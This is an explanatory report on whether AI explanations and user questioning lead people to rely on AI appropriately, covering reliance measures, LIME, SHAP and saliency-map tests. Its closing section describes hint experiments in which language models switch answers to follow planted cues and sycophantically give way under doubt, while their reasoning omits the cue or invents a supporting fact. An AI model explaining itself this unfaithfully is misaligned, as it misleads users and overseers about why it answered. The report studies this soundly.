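# Do explanations and questioning lead people to trust AI appropriately?

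## Distrust of AI and why explanation was proposed as a remedy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce answers, and people have to decide whether to act on them. Many of these systems are classifiers, which decide what category a case belongs to, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a loan applicant is likely to repay. A classifier learns its rule from past examples, and the rule often consists of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage. It can therefore answer almost any question in fluent prose and add reasons for its answer. Many people distrust both kinds of AI. To remedy this, researchers and governments have proposed explaining the systems' outputs and encouraging people to question them.

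### Trust and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for both a feeling and what people do about it, but researchers separate the two. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does with the system's output.

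Suppose a navigation app tells a driver to leave the motorway for a side road. She trusts the app if she believes the detour will get her home sooner, although she cannot see the traffic ahead. She relies on it if she takes the exit. If the side road turns out to be blocked, she has overrelied on the app by following a wrong answer. If she stays on the motorway and gets stuck in the jam the app predicted, she has underrelied on it by rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance would mean taking the app's good detours and ignoring its bad ones.

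Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it is not the only influence. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so a tired driver may follow directions from an app she doubts. Self-confidence matters too. In a 1994 study that Visser and colleagues describe, operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A remedy could therefore raise either trust or reliance without changing the other.

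### Distrust of an answer and distrust of the technology

The driver may doubt this particular detour, dislike what navigation companies do with her location data, or both. Explaining how a system reached an output could plausibly help with doubts about whether that output is right. It mostly doesn't address doubts about the technology or its makers, which concern jobs, privacy, power and motives.

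Recent surveys suggest that much public distrust is of this broader sort. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) described polls in which more Americans were using chatbots, even for information about their own health, but remained sceptical of AI companies and of AI's effect on society. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, found that the share of US adults who use chatbots daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while scepticism about AI continued. If people's main complaint were that they doubted the answers, they would probably use chatbots less than they do.

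The international picture is similar. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly and 83% expected a wide range of benefits from it. Seventy per cent thought regulation necessary, a demand on companies and governments that explaining a chatbot's answers would not meet. The newspaper also reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Widespread distrust of AI therefore exists alongside a good deal of unchecked reliance on it, and a remedy that simply made people more trusting could increase that reliance.

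These surveys do not clearly separate the two kinds of distrust. A respondent who is unwilling to trust "AI systems" may be thinking of wrong answers, employers, or both. But there is a theoretical reason to expect explanations to address only some of this distrust. Much research on trust in machines starts from a model of trust between people that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, in which a person judges another's ability, benevolence and integrity. An explanation of an output provides evidence mainly about ability, and very little about whether the company behind the system means well.

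### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Distrust of outputs has its own research literature, and its best-known finding has little to do with opacity. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with more than 2,300 participants. In the basic design, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's forecast and then the true result for each of 15 cases. Others saw how their own forecasts had turned out, others saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten further cases.

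Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the admissions task, and 90–97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to bet on it than participants who had not. This was true even of those who had watched the model beat the human forecaster, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allow the comparison. Seeing human errors did not make people less willing to bet on human forecasts in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion and compare it to driving, where people forgive their own bad choice of route but lose confidence in a GPS device that makes the same mistake.

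The result applies only to people who had seen the model err, although other researchers have often cited it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that in the control groups, where nobody had seen the model err, participants chose the model more often than the human. Their own experiments tested the effect of the label alone. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and guessed again. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice on average when told it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when told it came from "other people". The preference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted the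 opposite.

Algorithm appreciation also has limits. It weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and a stranger's. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Even the lay people who preferred the algorithm still relied on it too little, moving their estimates less than halfway towards advice that was nearly perfect.

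Later work has tried to say when each pattern occurs. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which approached zero in the most recent years. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* summarises a separate analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment. For example, they welcome it for sales forecasts but resist it for skin cancer diagnosis, even though it performs well there. These findings concern whether people prefer an AI or a human, and leave open whether people can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The bonus choice in the 2015 studies could not have shown this either,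 because participants had to accept or refuse the model for all their remaining forecasts at once.

### The argument for explanation

The usual case for explaining AI starts from its opacity. *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications professionals, argues that AI has a trust problem in large part because users put in a request and get back an answer without seeing what happened in between.

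1. People distrust AI systems because they cannot see how the systems reach their outputs.
2. An explanation lets them see it.
3. People who understand how a system works trust it as far as it deserves.
4. People whose trust fits the system follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

The view that trust *ought* to fit the system is a value judgement. The four claims above are wholly or largely empirical, and each could be false even if the others are true.

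The evidence that opacity causes the distrust is mixed. In their 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues gave all participants the same thin description of the model, so its workings were equally hidden from everyone, and participants lost confidence when they saw it make errors. Logg and colleagues told people almost nothing about their algorithm and found that people favoured it. However, in the surveys reported in *Do people like algorithms?*, a brief account of the data behind an algorithm significantly shifted the preferences of a large share of respondents, although at least a third had a clear preference that such information did not change. Opacity may also be the reason errors do so much damage, because a person who cannot see why a model failed cannot tell a fluke from a deep flaw, but this would need to be tested separately. Another possible remedy is to give people some control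 without explaining anything. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

An explanation can fail to remove opacity because the method produced a plausible account that does not match what the model computed, or because the reader cannot follow it.

The argument for explanation depends most on the step from understanding a system to trusting it as much as it deserves, and that step looks like the weakest. Visser and colleagues stress that trustworthiness is a property of the system, whereas trust belongs to the person and varies with expertise, personality and culture. Better information need not bring the two into line. In the 2015 studies, participants who saw accurate evidence that the model was superior ended up less willing to use it than participants who had seen nothing.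 Evidence about performance is not an explanation, but this result counts against any general assumption that better-informed people trust more accurately.

A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke gave early reason to doubt the last claim. Information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024).

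### DARPA's programme and the move to appropriate trust

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the most prominent attempt to put the argument into practice. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described AI as having become harder to understand as it became more effective. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were costly and brittle. Machine learning worked better, but people could not read the internal representations it built. The programme aimed to produce models and explanation techniques that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which alerts to pursue, knowing that many are false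 alarms.

Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrate the idea with a picture of a cat. An ordinary classifier outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93, while an explainable one adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows which visual feature it used. The user should then be able to answer questions such as "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" In their model of the process, the explanation informs the user's mental model, or working picture of how the system behaves. That picture can improve or worsen performance on the task, and the whole process results in trust that is "appropriate, or inappropriate". Gunning and Aha accepted that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked, and the programme's evaluation plan compared users with and without explanations.

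Many studies of explainable AI assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that explanations should increase trust. Visser and colleagues report the name "explainability-trust hypothesis" for this assumption. By that standard, an explanation that persuaded people to accept a wrong answer would count as a success, so this report asks about appropriate trust instead. Research on older kinds of automation had already found that people can trust a system too much or too little. Mehrotra and colleagues describe studies from the 1980s in which users followed computerised advice even when it was clearly incorrect, and accidents to which operators contributed by trusting their control systems too little. By 1997 Parasuraman and Riley had named these two failures misuse and disuse. Increasing trust reduces disuse but makes misuse worse.

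An explanation should help people decide whether to trust an answer, since it can show good grounds for the answer or expose bad ones. Visser and colleagues argue that the field has focused on showing good grounds and has neglected exposing bad ones. They suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude rather than as a lack of trust, so that a person can have high hopes for a system and still watch it closely. Appropriate trust became the common goal, though Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of it.

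People also want explanations so that they can contest decisions, whether or not they trust the system. If a bank refuses an applicant credit on the advice of a credit-scoring model, she needs to know why before she can object, for instance, that the model used a debt she has since repaid. Visser and colleagues mention Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as one of the pressures behind research on explanation. It gives people a right of access to data about themselves and to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. An explanation can help the applicant even if it makes her trust the bank's model less, but it must accurately describe what the model did, or she will dispute the wrong thing.

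### Three meanings of "questioning"

People were advised to question AI before chatbots existed, and this advice is vaguer than the advice to explain AI. It covers three practices, which differ in who asks the questions. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of an AI system can illustrate all three.

An interface can make users think before they accept an AI's reading. It might hide the reading until they have recorded their own, or make them wait before they can accept it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it does not require the AI to explain anything.

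In AI-framed questioning, the system asks her what a shadow's irregular edge suggests, instead of stating that the shadow has an irregular edge and is therefore probably malignant. She draws the conclusion herself, although the system has still chosen what she looks at.

She can also question the AI, typing "could this be an old scar?" or "are you sure?" and weighing the reply. DARPA's call already required something similar, a dialogue in which the user could "interact with and drill down into the explanation". Language models have made this kind of questioning common, but they are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user or give way when challenged, against the evidence. If the model withdraws its reading after she objects, the reading may have been wrong, or the model may only have given way.

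## How researchers measure whether trust is appropriate

To find out whether people follow an AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, researchers need cases where they know the correct answer and the participants don't. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran a typical experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Each of 200 participants read 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some made up by paid writers, and decided whether each one was genuine or fake. After each decision, they saw a classifier's answer and could keep or change their own. One group saw only the classifier's answer. The other also saw a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, shown as highlighted words.

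The researchers randomly chose which participants saw the highlighting, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the highlighting. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, which gave participants plenty of errors to catch.

This two-step design has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used the two-step design. The alternative is to show the case and the AI's answer together and ask for one decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this one-step design because many real decisions have no separate human judgement beforehand. Its drawback is that researchers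 can't tell what the person would have answered alone.

The two-step design also has drawbacks. People tend to stick to an answer they have committed to, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their participants less willing to take good advice. Recording an answer before seeing the AI's is also a form of cognitive forcing, a technique for reducing overreliance, so everyone in such an experiment, including the comparison group, is exposed to it.

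### Questionnaires and behaviour

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was similar with and without highlighted words explaining the AI classifier's answers (4.40 and 4.45). But participants who saw the highlighting switched to the classifier's answer more often when their own answer had been wrong and the classifier's was right.

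Other experiments have also found that stated trust and behaviour can change separately. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people a model's rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so one version of the forecasts corrected for this. Participants' decisions followed the corrected forecasts more closely than any other version, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions, except that they rated a control with random outcomes lowest. In Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 experiment, by contrast, beliefs changed but behaviour hardly did.

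People's ratings of how much they rely on an AI are related to how often they follow it, but they are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment with a language model, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between the two, which means self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

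People's trust ratings and their decisions to rely on an AI differ partly because a rating covers the whole system, while each decision concerns one case. Someone who trusts a classifier may still reject an answer she knows is wrong. A rating alone also doesn't show whether trust is appropriate, since five out of seven may be too much trust in one system and too little in another.

### Two ratios for cases of disagreement

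Researchers also have to be careful about which behaviour they count as reliance. If a participant thinks a review is fake and the classifier agrees, her final answer of "fake" is no evidence that she relied on the classifier. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. In a task with two possible answers, four outcomes remain.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer | Outcome |
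|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone whose reliance was always appropriate would score 100% on both.

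In the hotel experiment, highlighting words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. A self-reliance of 71.9% means that participants without highlighting switched to 28% of the wrong answers. They switched to only 30% of the right ones, so they were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted this group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. Participants with highlighting switched to 31% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones, so they distinguished between the two slightly better.

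The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In an image classification experiment with 126 people, *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that explanations shown with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the reverse trade-off for explanations that used examples, with higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions produced and lower relative self-reliance than with no explanation. Such a trade-off may mean only that people became more or less willing to switch, so researchers need a measure that separates this willingness from any improvement in judgement.

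### Discrimination

Signal detection theory, a body of work on how people tell a signal from noise, provides one way to measure whether trust is appropriate. Suppose that a user finds each answer from an AI more or less plausible. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers look good and some right ones look odd. The user accepts every answer that passes her threshold for plausibility. If she lowers the threshold, she accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. Moving the threshold does not change her discrimination, which is the distance between the average plausibility of right answers and that of wrong ones.

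Researchers estimate this distance with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Subtracting the raw percentages would ignore the fact that going from 90% to 95% takes a much larger shift along the curve than going from 50% to 55%. A d′ of 0 means that the user accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. Someone who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. The same two z values also give an estimate of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains how, for the different problem of when language models should act.

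*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.43, which is low. Their threshold for accepting advice was also too strict. Even among the disagreements, the AI was right more often than wrong, so they would have gained by accepting more of its answers.

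If a participant accepts none of four wrong answers, the acceptance rate is 0%, and d′ can't be calculated properly because z of 0% is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, so that none out of four becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. In one-step experiments, d′ also reflects what people already know, since an expert will accept right answers and reject wrong ones with or without help. The useful comparison in these experiments is therefore between d′ with and without an explanation on the same task.

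### Higher accuracy without better judgement

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A user works on a task with two possible answers, so whenever she rejects a wrong answer from the AI, she gives the right one. Without an explanation, she accepts 75% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, she accepts 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

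If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, without explanations she accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 72 right answers and rejects 5 wrong ones, making 77. If the AI is right in only 50 cases, the same acceptance and rejection rates give 62.5 correct decisions without explanations (37.5 + 25) and 57.5 with them (45 + 12.5).

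| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 75% |
| Correct decisions, AI right in 80 of 100 | 70 | 77 |
| Correct decisions, AI right in 50 of 100 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.61 |

In both situations, the explanation makes the user accept more of the AI's answers and slightly lowers her discrimination, from 0.67 to 0.61. A researcher who tested only the better AI and measured only accuracy would report that explanations improve decisions. One who asked about trust might well find that it had gone up too. Neither result would show that the user had become better at judging the AI's answers.

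Accepting more can help, as it does with the better AI, where the user makes seven more correct decisions. The best threshold for accepting depends on how often the AI errs and how serious each kind of mistake is, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. But if the explanation only increases acceptance, there are easier ways to do that. The user would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything, so she still does worse than the AI alone. She also falls short of complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Her gain turns into a loss if the AI starts to meet cases it handles badly.

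Schoeffer and colleagues show that people's accuracy can rise just because they accept more of an AI's answers. If a user can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts a share *A* of them at random from an AI with accuracy *p*, the user's expected accuracy in a two-answer task is *Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*). This rises with *A* whenever the AI is right more than half the time. They also describe two hypothetical interventions that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With the first, people accept only 30% of the AI's answers, all of them right. With the second, they accept 90% and reject only right answers. The two interventions look equally good if accuracy is the only measure.

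In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode the AI's wrong answers no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. The paper cautions against reading the higher score as evidence that people could tell correct from incorrect advice.

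### Proxy tasks and real decisions

A measure can also mislead if it is based on the wrong task. Researchers often test an explanation by asking participants to predict the AI's answer. If they can, the explanation has presumably taught them how the system works. This is a proxy task, used in place of the decisions the system is supposed to help with. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from the proxy task carry over to those decisions.

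Their participants looked at photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI helped them but was wrong in a quarter of cases. Its explanations were either photographs of four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

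On the proxy task, 58% of participants had more trust in the AI that showed similar plates, and 62% preferred it. But on the real task, 65% had more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, and 63% preferred it. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the explanation that users of the real system liked less.

A designer who relied on the real users' ratings would have done no better. When the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists, but they did about equally well with both when the AI was right (78% and 81%). These figures give a d′ of about 1.10 for similar plates and 0.83 for ingredient lists, so people were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones with similar plates, the explanation they trusted less. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

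Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains why the two tasks gave different results. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, as the proxy task requires, but in the real task of judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, and the researchers suspect that people in the real task avoided this work by going along with the AI. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them examine the explanations.

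Even the "real" task was a short online exercise for people with no stake in the meals. This is normal for the field. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. They also note that the usual measures assume an answer is either right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects it, but a chatbot's reply can be partly right, and the user can accept only part of it.

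## How explanations are produced and whether they give the real reasons

A participant in the hotel-review experiment who saw highlighted words would naturally assume that those words had led the classifier to its answer. That assumption is correct only if the highlighting method tracks what the classifier computed. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the output. Readers usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because an unfaithful one can still be clear and sensible.

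An explanation can expose a bad reason for an AI's decision only if it includes that reason. Suppose a classifier calls a review fake because of a stray formatting code, but the explanation points to the review's gushing tone. The explanation then leaves out the reader's only clue that something has gone wrong.

Some experiments avoided the issue by simulating the AI. Buçinca and colleagues simulated one that judged the fat content of meals, so the ingredients it listed as explanations didn't come from any real computation. Studies like this show how people react to explanations, but they can't show whether a real system's explanations would reveal its mistakes.

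### Readable models, similar examples and counterfactuals

The most direct way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. A bank might score applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments, and anyone could follow the sum. Short decision trees and short lists of rules work too. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. Such an explanation is faithful because it is the model itself, but only small models can be explained this way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in a points system with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight.

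The most accurate models are often too complex for people to understand, so most methods explain one output at a time, after the fact. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several kinds of explanation, including examples and counterfactuals. An explanation by example shows past cases that resemble the current one, like the photographs of similar plates in the meal experiment. If the system picks cases that the classifier represents in a similar way, they reflect something the classifier learned, whereas cases picked only because they look alike to people would be the same whatever it had learned.

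A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "you would have got the loan if you had repaid £2,000 of card debt". Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by running the model on the altered application. But many different changes might reverse the same refusal, and a bank that reports only one leaves out the rest.

### LIME

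Feature attribution is the kind of explanation that users of classifiers have seen most often. One of the best-known methods is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It treats the classifier as a sealed box and learns about it by asking it questions. For a text, it works like this:

1. Take the text to be explained and make many altered copies, each with some words removed at random.
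2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's outputs from which words are present, using no more than a set number of words.

The simple model adds up one weight per word, and these weights are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. Formally, it looks for the explanation

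ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, x is the input and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is, so the method looks for a good match that people can still read. Ribeiro and colleagues define the mismatch as

L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ records which words it kept, and π_x(z) is its weight. Errors on close copies therefore count for more than errors on distant ones. The idea resembles drawing a straight line along a short stretch of a winding road. The line fits well there and may be useless a mile further on.

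LIME can reveal unsuspected reasons for a classifier's predictions that its accuracy alone would not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

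Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has limits. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches will not reveal this, because the tint is everywhere. If the classifier's outputs follow a sharp curve even for inputs close to the original, no straight line will fit them. LIME can at least measure how well its simple model matches the classifier on the altered copies, and a designer could show users that figure. Even if the match were perfect, the simple model would describe only how the classifier's outputs depend on its inputs, because LIME uses no information about the steps in between.

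### Shapley values

A second approach to attribution comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, under the name SHAP. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 90 based on her income and credit history. It would give her 40 with no information about her, 60 with only her income, and 50 with only her credit history. Together, the two facts raise the score by 50, and SHAP calculates how much of that rise to attribute to each.

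The answer depends on which fact comes first, so the method averages over every order.

| Order | Rise from income | Rise from credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 (from 40 to 60) | 30 (from 60 to 90) |
| Credit history first | 40 (from 50 to 90) | 10 (from 40 to 50) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Income gets 30 and credit history gets 20, which add up to the rise of 50. For any number of features, the value for feature i is

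φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change when i is added to S. With two features, the first bracket is always one half.

Some explanation methods give each feature a score and add the scores up. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among these methods, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. LIME's usual settings are chosen by rule of thumb and don't guarantee all three.

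These properties do not guarantee that the numbers faithfully describe the model's computation. A model normally needs a value for every input, so it cannot simply be run without income. SHAP instead averages the model's output over the values the missing feature could take. This average is hard to calculate properly, and a common shortcut treats the features as unrelated. The model may then have to score impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of mortgage payments, and those scores affect the explanation. The number of feature sets also doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so most software estimates the SHAP values from a sample of the sets.

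The numbers are also easy to misread. The applicant's income score is 30, but without her income her total would drop by 40, from 90 to 50. Income alone adds 20 points, credit history alone adds 10, and another 20 appear only when the model has both. The method splits those 20 equally, which gives income its score of 30. That division is fair, but a counterfactual would tell an applicant more about what to change.

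### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, which colours each pixel by its apparent importance. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Researchers have developed many variants and often judged them by how sensible the maps looked.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that reflects what the model learned should change a great deal. In the second test, they trained a classifier on images with shuffled labels. It memorised over 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should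 differ from those of a classifier trained on the true labels, because the shuffled labels have no relationship to the images.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the model Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Two other methods gave mixed results. After several layers had been randomised, a picture of a bird was still recognisable in their maps, but the maps had changed in which pixels they marked as counting for or against the answer. A person glancing at them could easily have missed the change.

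Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier, yet its output looks much like a saliency map. The outline of a bird seems a good reason to answer "bird", so viewers infer for themselves that it explains the classifier's answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps when the model's weights were random. Failing the test on one task is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can depend on the model's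 weights and still misrepresent their effect, and for ordinary photographs nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

### How a language model explains itself

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far, and one is chosen. If a user then asks why it gave an answer, it generates a self-explanation the same way, with her question added to the text. Unlike LIME, which ran the classifier repeatedly to find out which words mattered, this process doesn't measure what influenced the answer.

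Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have caused the answer. A reasoning trace is written first, and the model generates its answer partly from that text, so the trace may well have influenced the result. Researchers have therefore hoped that traces would be more faithful than explanations written afterwards, and have tested whether they are.

### Hint experiments

The most common test adds something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, and Chua and Evans (2025) give an example in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* A model is asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash, and it correctly answers "Mississippian". When the researchers ask again and add that a Stanford professor thinks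 the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer. One kind of explanation acknowledges that Mississippian seems to fit best but defers to the professor. Another leaves out the professor and supports the new answer with an invented fact, that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

Turpin and colleagues found that planted cues systematically changed the answers of the models of the time, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned the cues. Chua and Evans repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length in writing before answering. They counted only cases where the model switched to the cued answer, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. When the cue was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.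 The rates were much lower for some other cues. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, hardly any model gave the user's doubt as the reason.

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the gap. Developers have trained ordinary chatbots on ratings of whole responses, including the reasoning, and a rater may prefer a confident argument to an admission that the chatbot deferred to a cue. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate responses, it scored those that didn't mention the cue higher. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the raters that companies used.

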